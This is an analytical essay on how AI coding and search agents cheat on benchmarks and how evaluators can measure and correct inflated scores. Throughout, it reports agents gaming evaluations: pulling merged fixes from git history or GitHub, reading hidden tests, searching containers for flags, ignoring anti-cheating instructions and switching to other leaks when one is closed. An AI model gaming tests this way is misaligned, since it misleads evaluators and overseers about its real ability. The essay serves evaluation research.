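How a model treats one kind of decoy poorly predicts how it treats others. In the text games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened the hidden solution in 1.8% of runs but exploited planted bugs in 36%. GLM-5.1 opened the solution in 10% and read its opponent's secret instructions in 60%. Roth, Bercovich and Efroni found the same when they ran four of the models from their study on other benchmarks. Of the four, GLM-5.2 hacked most often on the researchers' own tasks but least often on ImpossibleBench, where cheating means passing tests that contradict the specification.

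A decoy rate therefore shows how often an agent takes a particular kind of answer when that answer is as easy to find as the decoy. That may be enough to compare models or prompts under the same conditions, but it can't tell us how many passes came from real leaks.

### Whether agents recognize bait

If agents rarely take decoys, the reason could be only that they recognized the bait. *Honeyquest for LLMs* (2026), by Prinos, Brush and Denton of the security company Horizon3.ai, tested whether 21 language models recognize and avoid traps. According to the company's summary, *Hacking the Hackers*, the models examined 174 file listings, web requests and similar records, some of which contained traps. The models attacked traps in 78.5% of cases, while 47 human security testers in an earlier study did so in 37%. Even when a model's reasoning identified a trap, it attacked 73% of the time. Claude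 Opus 4.8 mentioned a trap in 98% of its reasoning and still fell for 73% of them.

Across models, the correlation between recognizing traps and falling for them was only 0.08. The company concludes that recognizing traps is essentially no help in predicting whether a model will resist them. But with 21 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.49, so a moderate relationship in either direction is still possible.

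In *Rethinking Cyber Deception for AI Attackers*, the security blogger hrbrmstr (2026) points out that each model answered in a single turn, without tools or memory. The models were also playing attackers, and marking a line as worth attacking had no consequences for them. A coding agent that suspects a solution was planted has more reason to leave it alone, especially if the task forbids reading it. The study shows that a model can recognize a decoy and still not avoid it, but the 73% figure probably doesn't apply to answer files.

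Experiments with working agents have had mixed results. Tracebit, which sells decoys for cloud systems, had ten models attack a live Amazon cloud environment. Its decoys gave a warning before the attack succeeded in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise. Telling a model that decoys might be present sharply reduced the number of full compromises. This study and Honeyquest measured different things, so that result need not conflict with Honeyquest's, although hrbrmstr thinks it does. A warned agent can still touch decoys while becoming too cautious or too distracted to finish its attack.

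*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) found this pattern with RedHerring, a defense that adds decoys to a codebase to slow down agents looking for security flaws. Even when the researchers warned Qwen3.8-Flash about decoys, it spent about 30% of its output tokens on them and confirmed 37.2% fewer real flaws than in the same code without decoys. The warning also reduced the number of flaws it found in code without decoys.

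Both the decoy and the warning can therefore change the score, so an evaluator should keep decoy runs separate from the runs that measure ability. Evaluators also need to replace decoys, because Roth, Bercovich and Efroni published all their environments and transcripts, and later models may learn from training data that an `admin/` folder full of answers is a test.

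## Correcting scores from runs already recorded

Once a detector has flagged some passing runs in a finished evaluation, the evaluator has to decide what score to report. The evaluator can count the flagged passes as failures, drop those runs from the average, or have the agent attempt the affected tasks again with the leak closed. These corrections can give very different scores because they measure different things. Counting flagged passes as failures gives the share of all runs that passed with no sign of exploitation. Dropping them gives the pass rate among the remaining runs. Rerunning the tasks estimates how often the agent would pass without the leak, which is what most readers take a benchmark score to mean.

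### Three rates from one set of logs

Suppose an evaluation has N runs. Let S be the number of clean passes, C the number of flagged passes, and D the number of failed runs in which the agent tried to obtain the answer. Then

pass rate = (S + C) / N

clean-solve rate = S / N

attempt rate = (C + D) / N.

Kouremetis and colleagues call the second figure the solve rate and the third cheat propensity. With a prompt that didn't mention cheating, they ran 22 models once on each of 23 challenges, for a total of 506 runs. There were 132 clean passes and 78 flagged ones, so the pass rate was 210/506, or 41.5%, and the clean-solve rate was 132/506, or 26.1%. The agents tried to cheat in 167 runs, an attempt rate of 33.0%, and 89 of those runs failed.

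The attempt rate describes the agent's behavior and doesn't correct the score. In a shorter web version of the study, Kouremetis and colleagues argue that counting only successful cheating understates the problem. A model that looks for a published solution on every task but finds one for only three is very different from a model that never looks, even if their scores are similar.

Dropping runs gives two more possible scores. Without the 78 flagged passes, the agents passed 132 of 428 runs, or 30.8%. Without all 167 runs that contained an attempt, they passed 132 of 339, or 38.9%. Readers can calculate all of these figures if the evaluator publishes S, C, D and N.

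Every corrected score also depends on the detector's accuracy. Let r be its recall and f the share of honest passes that it wrongly flags. If X of the P passes really involved cheating, the expected number of flags is

C = r·X + f·(P − X), so X = (C − f·P) / (r − f).

Dreadnode's r and f are unknown, but the formula shows how much they could change the clean-solve rate. With r = 90% and f = 2%, the 78 flags imply about 84 cheated passes, and the clean-solve rate falls slightly, to 24.9%. With the same f and r = 60%, close to what Claude Opus 4 achieved on the long transcripts in ImpossibleBench, the flags imply about 127 cheated passes and a clean-solve rate of 16.4%.

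### Why the clean-solve rate is not the agent's ability

Even with a perfect detector, the clean-solve rate would count every task on which the agent cheated as one it couldn't solve, which can far understate its ability. With no instruction about cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges, but only 8 of those passes were clean. Under the standard prompt, which told it not to cheat, it passed 20, all of them clean.

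Opus 4.8 passed 11 challenges by cheating in the first condition. In the second, with the instruction, it solved all but three challenges without cheating. Even if all three were among the 11, it could solve at least eight of the 11 without cheating, unless the audit missed cheating in the later runs.

The correction also distorts rankings. Among the 22 models run without an anti-cheating instruction, Opus 4.8 tied for second place by pass rate but came eighth by clean-solve rate. With the standard prompt, which includes that instruction, it had the highest clean-solve rate. Using the clean-solve rate from the runs without the instruction to measure skill would have placed Opus 4.8 behind several models that solved far fewer challenges when told not to cheat.

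The results for all models show a similar pattern, including those under the severe prompt, which threatened automatic failure.

| | No instruction | Standard prompt | Severe prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 506 | 483 | 506 |
| Clean passes | 132 | 174 | 174 |
| Flagged passes | 78 | 30 | 11 |
| Pass rate | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Clean-solve rate | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Attempt rate | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |

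The standard column excludes the invalid Grok 4.20 runs. For the other 21 models, the standard prompt barely changed the pass rate, from 42.4% to 42.2%, but raised the clean-solve rate from 26.9% to 36.0%, so far fewer passes involved cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that the instructions made agents attempt challenges they would otherwise have cheated on, and that some of those attempts succeeded.

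This makes it hard to accept the study's claim that cheating accounts for the entire 15-point gap between the pass rate and the clean-solve rate. The severe prompt provides a rough alternative estimate. The agents' honest pass rate was 34.4% if none of its 11 flagged passes would have succeeded without cheating, and 36.6% if all of them would have. On that basis, cheating accounts for about five to seven points of the original 41.5% pass rate, less than half the gap.

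The study's figures for individual models have the same problem. It describes GPT-5.4's original score as inflated fivefold, because only 2 of its 10 passes were clean. But GPT-5.4 had 9 clean passes under the standard prompt and 7 under the severe one, and the original 10 passes are about 1.1 to 1.4 times those counts.

An instruction only partly substitutes for closing the leak. It may make an agent more cautious about legitimate actions, and some agents ignore it. Eight models still produced flagged passes under the severe prompt. Runs with web cheating fell from 161 to 25, but runs in which agents searched their own container for the flag or grading files rose from 15 to 20. Seven models did this only under the severe prompt.

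### How much could be chance

Each model attempted each challenge only once per prompt, so some differences in results between prompts are due to chance. To estimate how many, Kouremetis and colleagues looked at challenges on which a model didn't cheat under either of two prompts. The result changed from pass to fail, or the reverse, 18.9% of the time. They conclude that two runs of the same model over all 23 challenges can differ by about four passes by chance.

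A short calculation gives the same figure. If each challenge has an 18.9% chance of changing its result, and changes in either direction are equally likely, the standard deviation of the difference in passes is

√(23 × 0.189) ≈ 2.1.

About 95% of differences should fall within two standard deviations, or roughly four passes. Opus 4.8's increase of 12 clean passes is far outside this range, and its drop from 20 clean passes under the standard prompt to 14 under the severe one is also outside it. The severe prompt may have made the model too cautious, but with this many models, one difference of six could still be chance.

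For all 506 runs, the same calculation gives a range of about 20 passes. The total fell by 25 between no instruction and the severe prompt, so the decrease is probably real. The true range may be somewhat wider, though, because the calculation leaves out challenges on which the model cheated. If agents tend to cheat on challenges they can solve only some of the time, results on those challenges would vary more than average.

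Small changes in cheating need the same caution. The web version reports that the prompts increased cheating in four models, but the full paper attributes the small increases to normal variation between runs. The largest increase was in Gemini 3 Flash, which tried to cheat on 7 challenges without an instruction and on 16 with the standard prompt. Even that increase wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

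### When each correction works

The correction that comes closest to the score without the leak depends on when the agent opens the leaked answer. Suppose two agents can each solve half of their tasks unaided, the leaked answer always leads to a pass, and the detector makes no errors. The first agent always tries the task honestly and opens the answer only if it fails. The second opens the answer at the start of a random half of its runs and works honestly in the rest.

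| Treatment of flagged runs | Agent that cheats when stuck | Agent that cheats at random |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 100% | 75% |
| Count as failures | 50% | 25% |
| Drop | 100% | 50% |
| Rerun once with the leak closed | 75% | 50% |
| **Score without the leak** | **50%** | **50%** |

Counting flagged passes as failures gives the right score for the first agent, because it cheats only where its honest work has failed. It halves the second agent's score, because half of the runs with cheating would have passed anyway. Dropping the flagged runs gives the right score for the second agent but is useless for the first, because it removes every run in which the agent's honest work failed.

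Rerunning only the flagged runs also favors the first agent, which keeps every pass from its first attempts and gets a second attempt at each task it failed. Half of those second attempts succeed, so its score rises from 50% to 75%. To avoid this bias, the evaluator has to rerun the whole benchmark with the leak closed and replace all the old results, including the clean passes.

Real agents seem to fall between these two extremes. Dreadnode found that cheating began anywhere from the first steps of a session to its final quarter. When agents were given no instruction about cheating, the median start was 42% of the way through. An evaluator can check this timing in the transcripts before choosing a correction, although an early search doesn't prove that the agent could have solved the task.

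If agents cheat more on hard tasks, dropping the runs where they cheated creates a second bias, because the remaining runs are on easier tasks on average. The hack-free win rate for planted answers has the same bias, and a formula gives its size.

Let p be the agent's honest success rate on a task and f the share of runs on that task in which it cheats. If cheating is random within each task, dropping the flagged runs gives an expected score of about

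mean(p) − cov(f, p) / (1 − mean(f)),

where cov is the covariance, which is negative if f tends to be high when p is low. For the agent in the earlier example, which hacked in 40 of 50 hard games and no easy ones, the covariance is −0.14 and the mean of f is 0.4. The formula turns its honest score of 0.55 into 0.55 + 0.14/0.6, or 0.78. The error disappears only if cheating is unrelated to difficulty.

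In one extreme case, Opus 4.8 tried to cheat on 15 of the 23 challenges under Dreadnode's neutral prompt and solved the other 8. Dropping every run with a cheating attempt would give it a score of 8/8, or 100%, while counting the flagged passes as failures gives it 35%.

Dropping flagged runs does less harm when each task has several runs. The evaluator can calculate each task's pass rate from its unflagged runs and then give every task equal weight, which keeps the mix of easy and hard tasks the same. But this doesn't help with an agent that cheats only when stuck, and it doesn't work for a task whose runs were all flagged.

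### UserSWE's rule for voiding a score

The results also depend on which flags count. Dreadnode counts a pass as flagged even if the agent searched for a published solution, found nothing and solved the challenge itself. *UserSWE* (Wu, Luo et al., 2026) uses a narrower rule. Its benchmark tests coding agents on 72 bug-fixing tasks in which a simulated user reveals information over several turns. After each batch of runs, an audit agent checks the records for 13 kinds of problem, such as an answer the coding agent found online or a later fix it took from the repository's history.

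A flag makes a score untrustworthy only if the flagged behavior changed the final verdict. The one exception is when the benchmark itself changes a test. Some tests reject a working solution because it uses a different function name from the developers' fix. The benchmark can then accept a rewritten test, provided the new test fails on the original code, the agent's solution passes it without breaking anything else, and a reviewing model approves.

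A similar rule lets the agent read general documentation while it works, but not the task's own issue reports, pull requests, later releases or published fixes. A violation ends the run and makes it unscorable only if the agent obtained and used protected material about the task.

In the date-parser example, an agent would keep its score if it tried to download the fix but had no network access, or if it wrote a correct fix before opening the later commit and changed nothing afterward. An agent that pasted the three lines after its own attempt failed would lose its score.

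This rule avoids penalizing harmless attempts, but it's harder to apply than Dreadnode's. Whether cheating changed the verdict depends on what the agent would have submitted otherwise, which the audit agent can only infer. The answer is fairly clear if the agent obtained nothing or had already finished. If it read the fix after two failed attempts, it might still have succeeded on the third without it. If the evaluator leaves runs marked unscorable out of the average, they create the same bias as dropped runs.

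### Anthropic's corrections

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives examples of both rerunning flagged tasks and counting them as failures. The main example is BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that a model must answer by searching the web. After publishing its results, Anthropic improved its detection pipeline and found more answers that the model had reached in unintended ways.

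For the version in which one agent delegates research to others, the new pipeline flagged 11 problems. Anthropic blocked the sources of the leaks and reran those problems. The model answered 8 of the 11 correctly, so the score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. Counting all 11 as wrong would have lowered it to about 85.9%.

For its best result with a single agent, Anthropic flagged three solutions and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The model might have solved some of the three problems if it had tried them again. The first correction also removed three correct answers, or 0.24 percentage points, but only after the model had failed those problems on a rerun without the known leaks.

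The reruns are good evidence that a flagged pass often doesn't depend on the leak, although 11 problems are too few to estimate how often. They also gave the model a second attempt on only those problems, but this can't have affected the overall score much, because the 8 recovered answers are worth only 0.63 points. Anthropic rechecked only the best-scoring single-agent setup, so the other single-agent results in the system card may still include unintended solutions.

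Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed every transcript from the version of Humanity's Last Exam with web access, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, and flagged runs that seemed to have found the answer on a page discussing the exam. People then checked the flagged transcripts, and Anthropic counted confirmed cases as wrong. An improved pipeline later found three cases that the first had missed, which lowered the score from 53.1% to 53.0%.

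Kouremetis and colleagues report that Anthropic checked transcripts from Claude Opus 4.7's software engineering evaluations and excluded cheated trials from the scores. If Anthropic dropped those trials entirely, the scores could be too high for the reasons above, especially if the model cheated more on hard tasks. They also report that Anthropic didn't apply the same check to the model's cybersecurity results. They reviewed system cards and technical reports from seven developers. Four of the developers had evaluated cybersecurity skills, and none reported auditing those results for cheating.

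### METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol

A correction can matter much more when the result depends on a few difficult tasks. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model can complete it half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test includes over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent harness. METR's definition of cheating covers the use of leaked answers and other exploits of the test environment.

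| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. The choice matters because results on long tasks largely determine the horizon. If the model fails most of them, its success rate drops below 50% within the range of task lengths tested. If it passes most of them, the evaluator has to estimate where the rate would drop below 50% on tasks longer than any in the test. METR considers 270 hours well beyond the range in which its tasks give reliable results.

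Dropping the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and giving every task equal weight can't repair the score when tasks have no data. The upper end of the resulting interval is almost 900 times the lower end, so the estimate of 71 hours shouldn't be treated as a compromise between the other two estimates.

The lowest estimate isn't a reliable measure of ability either, since GPT-5.6 Sol might have been able to complete some of the tasks it cheated on honestly. The estimate's interval of 5 to 40 hours is calculated as if every cheating run would otherwise have failed, so the real uncertainty is greater. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results and the long-term trend in AI progress that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond those of the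 best existing models.

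## Running the same agent with and without the leak

METR's three estimates are far apart because nobody knows how GPT-5.6 Sol would have done on the long tasks without cheating. An evaluator who can still run the agent can find out by making a copy of each task with the leak removed and running the agent on both versions.

### The paired design

For the date parser, the open version keeps the later commits in the `.git` folder and the closed version lacks them. Everything else stays the same: the model and its settings, harness, prompt, tools, time and token limits, and grader. The evaluator should also alternate between open and closed runs, since a provider can change a model from one week to the next.

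Closing a leak can break a task, so the evaluator first checks that the developers' fix passes and the unmodified code fails, both with and without the leak. For example, removing git tags can break projects that read their version number from them when they build. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which trains software engineering agents, therefore keeps the tags on earlier commits, although a stricter version of its policy removes every tag. If the cleaning fails, the run doesn't count.

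Let oᵢ be the share of open runs that pass task i, and cᵢ the share of closed runs that pass it. Over N tasks, the gap G introduced earlier becomes

G = (1/N) Σ (oᵢ − cᵢ).

If every task has the same number of runs in each version, G is the open pass rate minus the closed one. Pairing the tasks still matters because differences in difficulty affect pass rates far more than most leaks do. Comparing each task's open runs with its own closed runs removes that variation.

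### Repeated runs and a paired test

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent ten times on each version of eight tasks. The numbers here are invented.

| Task | Passes, leak open | Passes, leak closed | Difference in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 9 | +0.1 |
| C | 9 | 4 | +0.5 |
| D | 8 | 1 | +0.7 |
| E | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| F | 7 | 8 | −0.1 |
| G | 6 | 2 | +0.4 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |
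| **Total** | **60 of 80** | **44 of 80** | **mean +0.2** |

The gap is 20 points, and nearly all of it comes from tasks C, D and G. On A and E, the agent may have read the answer in every open run, but it could have passed without it.

If the leak made no difference, the open and closed runs of a task would be interchangeable. To test this, the evaluator can shuffle the labels "open" and "closed" among the 20 runs of each task, recompute the gap, and repeat many times. Fewer than one shuffle in 1,000 would give a gap of 20 points or more in either direction, so the leak almost certainly affected these eight tasks.

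To test whether the leak would also affect other tasks like these eight, the evaluator treats each task's difference as one observation and flips its sign at random. Five of the differences aren't zero, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations of signs, and six of those (19%) have a mean at least as far from zero as 0.2. Eight tasks are therefore too few to generalize from, even with 160 runs. Adding tasks would help much more than adding runs.

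On large benchmarks, evaluators often run each task only once with the leak open and once with it closed. If b tasks pass only with the leak open and c pass only with it closed, the gap in pass rate across all N tasks is (b − c)/N. If the leak has no effect, b − c has a standard deviation of about √(b + c), which is the basis of McNemar's test. The test can show that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but not which tasks produced it.

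### Cursor's study

Cursor's 2026 study combined a transcript audit with a paired experiment. An auditing agent read 731 trajectories of Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, one for each public task. It received the problem statement and the full trajectory, but not the result, and decided whether Opus had retrieved the known answer. According to Jain, Opus had done so in 63% of the passing runs.

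In one typical run, the agent queried GitHub's API for the list of files changed by the merged pull request, and the API's response also included the changes themselves. Retrieval didn't guarantee a pass. The auditor found web lookups in 57% of all trajectories, or about 417, more than the number of passes it labeled as retrieved.

Cursor then ran the benchmark again in a strict harness with two changes:

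1. It deleted the `.git` folder and created a new repository with a single commit. The original history came back only for scoring.
2. It blocked the network, except for a proxy that let agents install dependencies from an approved list of package registries.

The study reports results for three models on SWE-bench Pro and 18 configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual. The table includes all three models and a selection of the 18 configurations. The words in brackets are effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers.

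| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| Pro | Opus 4.6 | Not given | Not given | Under 1 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (high) | 83.09% | 79.26% | 3.8 |
| Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
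| Multilingual | Opus 4.7 (max) | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

The strict harness changed the ranking as well as the scores. On Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth of the 18 configurations to last, while Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose from 15th to eighth.

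Jain gives no error ranges or number of runs. The Multilingual percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300, so they are probably averages over several runs. On Pro, suppose Cursor ran each task once per version and 200 of the 731 results differed between versions. The standard deviation of the gap would be √200, or about 14 tasks, which is 1.9 percentage points. The gaps for Composer 2.5 and Opus 4.8 are far too large to be chance. The gap for Opus 4.6 would have a margin of error of almost four points, so it's compatible with no effect or a modest one.

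Jain concludes that newer, more sophisticated models hack far more than older ones. Among Claude models at maximum effort, the Multilingual gap grows from 0.3 to 4.3 to 9.1 points. But Jain notes that GPT models don't follow this pattern, and GPT-5.5 has slightly smaller gaps than GPT-5.4 at the same effort. The gap measures how much retrieval raised the score, so it can change even if the agent retrieves answers equally often.

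### Why so many reads changed so few results

Opus 4.8 Max passed 637 of the 731 tasks in the standard harness, and about 401 of those passes (63%) were retrieved. In the strict harness, which sealed the environment, it passed about 534, or 103 fewer. If all the lost passes were among the 401 and nothing else changed, about 26% of the retrieved passes (103/401) depended on the leak.

Both assumptions are doubtful. Some of the other 236 passes may also have failed on the second attempt, and some of the 94 tasks that failed the first time may have passed. If u is the number of other passes lost and w the number of tasks newly passed, the share of retrieved passes that failed when sealed is

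(103 − u + w) / 401.

With u = 24 and w = 0, the share is 20%. With u = 0 and w = 20, it is 31%. Cursor could calculate the exact share from its task-level results, but the article doesn't include them.

Opus 4.8 Max passed 534 tasks in the strict harness. At most 330 of these could be tasks it had failed earlier (94) or passed without the auditor labeling the pass as retrieved (236). The auditor must therefore have labeled the first pass as retrieved on at least 204 of them. So, assuming one run per version, the model passed at least 51% of the tasks with retrieved passes again after Cursor closed the leaks.

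Chance also affects the estimate. All 401 runs passed, but some passed by luck, and a few would fail if Cursor repeated them with the leaks open. Not every loss in the strict harness is therefore due to the leak. Repeating the open runs would measure this effect. Errors by the auditor matter too. If 10% of its "retrieved" labels were wrong, the 103 lost passes would be 29% of the remaining 361 runs.

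An agent can read many leaked answers and still show a small gap if it could have solved most of those tasks anyway. Opus 4.8 Max passes 73% of tasks in the strict harness. If it looked up fixes regardless of difficulty, it would be expected to fail 27% of the 401 tasks without the leak, or about 108. The actual loss was 103. If it had looked up fixes only on tasks it couldn't solve, all 401 passes would have depended on the leak, and its sealed score would have been 236/731, or 32%. Its clean-solve rate is also 32%, so using that rate to estimate its sealed performance would give a figure about 41 points too low.

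The close match between 108 and 103 may be partly luck, given the assumptions behind both numbers. The match also contrasts with Gui's finding that agents usually search after getting stuck. Gui's agents had no web access and worked on tasks chosen to be hard. When an agent can get the fix with one web request, it may look it up early because that is quick.

### Datacurve's audit

Datacurve, which builds training data for coding models, audited the same benchmark while promoting its own, DeepSWE. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* describes the method. Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random, ran each of ten model configurations three times per task, and had a language model review the results. It labeled a run "CHEATED" if the agent passed by reading the merged fix, usually with `git log --all` or `git show`.

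More than 12% of the reviewed runs by Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 received this label. These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Gemini models stayed near 1%, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had none. In a later talk that AI Engineer's *DeepSWE* (2026) summarizes, Datacurve's James Shi said 25% and 18% were how often the models tried to recover the fix. The earlier description of these figures as shares of passes fits the numbers better. If a model passes about half its runs, and an eighth of all its runs are passes it got by cheating, then those runs are about a quarter of its passes.

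With about 90 runs per model, the 25% figure is based on roughly a dozen runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 14% to 39%. The actual interval should be wider, because three runs of the same task tend to have similar results.

AWS AI Labs reran these tasks with the history removed in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, which Datacurve didn't do. The AWS experiment isolates a single leak better than Cursor's because its two sets of containers have identical working files, and the sanitized ones lack only the later commits and development branches. Each model attempted all 731 tasks five times.

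| Study | Measure for Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Datacurve | Passes that used the fix from git history | About 25% |
| AWS AI Labs | Tasks with a `git show` of the fix | 4.67% |
| AWS AI Labs | Gap after removing later history | 6.87 points |
| Cursor | Gap after removing all history and most network access | Under 1 point |

In the AWS runs, Opus 4.6 fell 6.87 points, from 57.45% to 50.58%. The first score has a margin of 1.6 points. If the second has a similar margin, the gap's margin is about 2.3 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap is larger than the share of tasks with a `git show` of the fix, probably because that count misses other ways to print the fix, such as `git log -p`.

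Datacurve's count and the AWS gap are compatible. If Opus 4.6 cheats in about 12% of runs and its score falls about seven points without the history, roughly half of the cheating runs needed the history to pass. The comparison is rough because the two numbers come from different runs.

Cursor's result is harder to explain, because its strict harness closed more leaks than AWS's, yet Opus 4.6 lost less. The prompts may be part of the reason. AWS encourages Claude models to use tools heavily, for example by telling them to make at least 50 tool calls, and an agent that explores more will find the later commits more often. Jain likewise reports more hacking attempts when Cursor told the model to keep working without stopping. In the AWS study, an explicit instruction to inspect git history produced a 21-point gap for Qwen3-Coder Next. Cursor and AWS also used different harnesses, and Jain doesn't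 state the effort setting for Opus 4.6 on Pro.

The results for GPT-5.4 also differ. Datacurve found no cases in about 90 runs, while AWS found that the model used `git show` to view the fix on 5.33% of tasks, and measured a gap of 3.32 points. If 5.33% is the rate per run, the chance of finding no cases in 90 runs is below 1%. If it is the share of tasks on which at least one of five runs did this, the rate per run could be as low as 1%, and finding none would be unsurprising.

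Because of these differences between harnesses, subtracting one group's closed score from another's open score can give a misleading gap. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, hid the git history and blocked GitHub in its own tests. In CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Opus 4.6 scored 56.7%, six points above its sanitized score at AWS. Subtracting the CAIS score from the open AWS score would give a gap of 0.75 points, instead of the 6.87 points between AWS's own open and sanitized scores.

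### The withdrawn scores and the firms' interests

Datacurve appears not to have withdrawn its own scores, despite a claim that it did. Mentat's *The benchmark that caught itself* opens by reporting that the benchmark had to retract scores because its testers leaked the answer to a model, but later attributes the withdrawn numbers to an auditor who had posted low results for one model. The auditor's run applied the hidden tests before the agent started, so the agent could read them. This leak was real, but the article gives no evidence that it affected Datacurve's published leaderboard.

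Datacurve's *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) prints the original results beside the new ones. The update responds to a possible leak in the first version, where an agent might have found a similar feature in the repository's later history if the project had added one. Datacurve searched the projects in June 2026, found no such feature, and concluded that the first results were free of this kind of cheating. The new version still deletes the later history.

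Both companies benefit from doubts about public benchmarks. Datacurve sells training data and promotes DeepSWE as an alternative to SWE-bench Pro. Cursor sells a code editor with its own model, Composer, and recommends private benchmarks like its CursorBench. Still, Cursor reported that its own Composer 2.5 had the largest gap on SWE-bench Pro. VentureBeat notes that Scale AI, which maintains SWE-bench Pro, also sells evaluation services to the companies whose models it ranks.

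### Blocking one site that hosts the answers

Scale AI had already run a similar experiment on web search. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (Han, Mankikar and colleagues, 2025) tested three search agents from Perplexity on the benchmarks Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. Copies of all three were available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. The researchers logged every page the agents retrieved and searched the page addresses for the benchmarks' names.

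The agents retrieved such a copy for about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1% in SimpleQA, and 2% to 4% in GPQA. One agent worked out its own answer, found a different one in the dataset, and submitted that instead.

The researchers then ran the affected questions again with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means 15 percentage points, it would lower the total score on Humanity's Last Exam by only about half a point. They chose these questions because the agent had found a copy, whether or not it answered correctly, which avoids the bias from lucky passes that affects the estimate for Opus 4.8.

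Results on GPQA show why evaluators need to compare the same questions with and without the leak. When researchers blocked the site where agents had found copies of the questions, the accuracy of one agent, Sonar Deep Research, dropped on the same questions. Yet with the site available, agents had been no more accurate on the questions where they found a copy than on the others. The questions with copies may have been harder, which would have hidden the benefit.

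The study also compared normal search with three other settings: no search, search limited to Hugging Face, and search limited to pages from before the benchmark's release. Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with normal search as without search. Blocking only Hugging Face lowered the score far less. An evaluator who disabled search and attributed the whole difference to leaked answers would have greatly overestimated the leak's effect. The date limit also lowered scores, which suggests that newer pages on other sites leaked answers too. But it also removed useful new pages, and Perplexity's date filter misses pages without a recorded date.

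### Help that disappears with the leak

The same problem affects coding tasks. Cursor's strict harness removes documentation and forum posts along with published fixes, and its single-commit repository removes older history that a programmer could legitimately consult. Part of the score gap it measures may therefore come from losing legitimate help. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* evaluation blocks the network but removes only the repository history after the original issue.

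Other changes between two harnesses can affect scores just as much. When Datacurve moved to DeepSWE v1.1, it changed the grading, fixed dependencies and removed unreliable tests. Score changes across ten configurations ranged from −3.8 to +9.1 points, although Datacurve had found no leaked solutions in either version. Some of this variation is chance, because DeepSWE has only 113 tasks, but it is still a reason to change nothing except the leak.

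An evaluator can estimate how much of the score drop comes from losing documentation and old history by running the same two harnesses on similar tasks that have no published answer. Suppose sealing lowers the score by 14 points on public bugs and by 3 points on unpublished ones. The leak then accounts for about 11 of the 14 points, provided that documentation and old history help the agent equally on both sets. Jain doesn't report such a control, although Cursor has private tasks that might be suitable.

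### Agents that switch to another route

Closing one leak at a time can miss the effect of leaks, because the agent may switch to another one. After Zarov and colleagues removed the local history, agents in training fetched fixes from GitHub instead. An evaluator can detect switching by testing every combination of open and closed leaks, as in this invented example.

| | Network open | Network restricted |
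|---|---|---|
| Later history kept | 87% | 86% |
| Later history removed | 86% | 73% |

Closing either leak alone seems to lower the score by one point, but closing both lowers it by 14. Cursor changed both together, so we can't tell from its results how much each leak contributed.

Closing a leak can also waste the agent's time. The agents in Gui's sealed environment kept searching for a fix that wasn't there. Under a fixed budget, such searches leave fewer steps for solving the task, so the agent may score lower than it would in an environment where it had no reason to expect an answer. The evaluator can check for this by counting the tokens spent on searches in runs with the leak closed and looking for failed runs that ran out of time.

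Some models in Gui's study recognized that they were in a sandboxed benchmark and kept searching anyway. A missing history or a dead connection could make an agent more suspicious and change its behavior in other ways. The gap between the runs with and without the leak would then include the effect of that change.

### Leaks that stay open in both versions

A paired experiment measures only the leaks that the evaluator closes. If another copy of the answer remains in both versions, the score with the leak closed is too high and the gap between the two scores is too small. Removing git history, for example, would leave the copies that *Maco-RL* found in build output and parallel source folders. CAIS blocked five GitHub addresses but warned that stronger models might find other routes. Cursor's proxy still allows package registries, which may offer newer releases that contain the fix.

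An agent can learn that a fix exists even from a compiled program. While working on a 2019 bug in jq, a tool for processing data files, one agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the system. That copy was newer than the fix, so the bug didn't appear. The agent concluded that someone had already solved it and began looking for the solution. Neither of Cursor's two changes would remove the installed copy.

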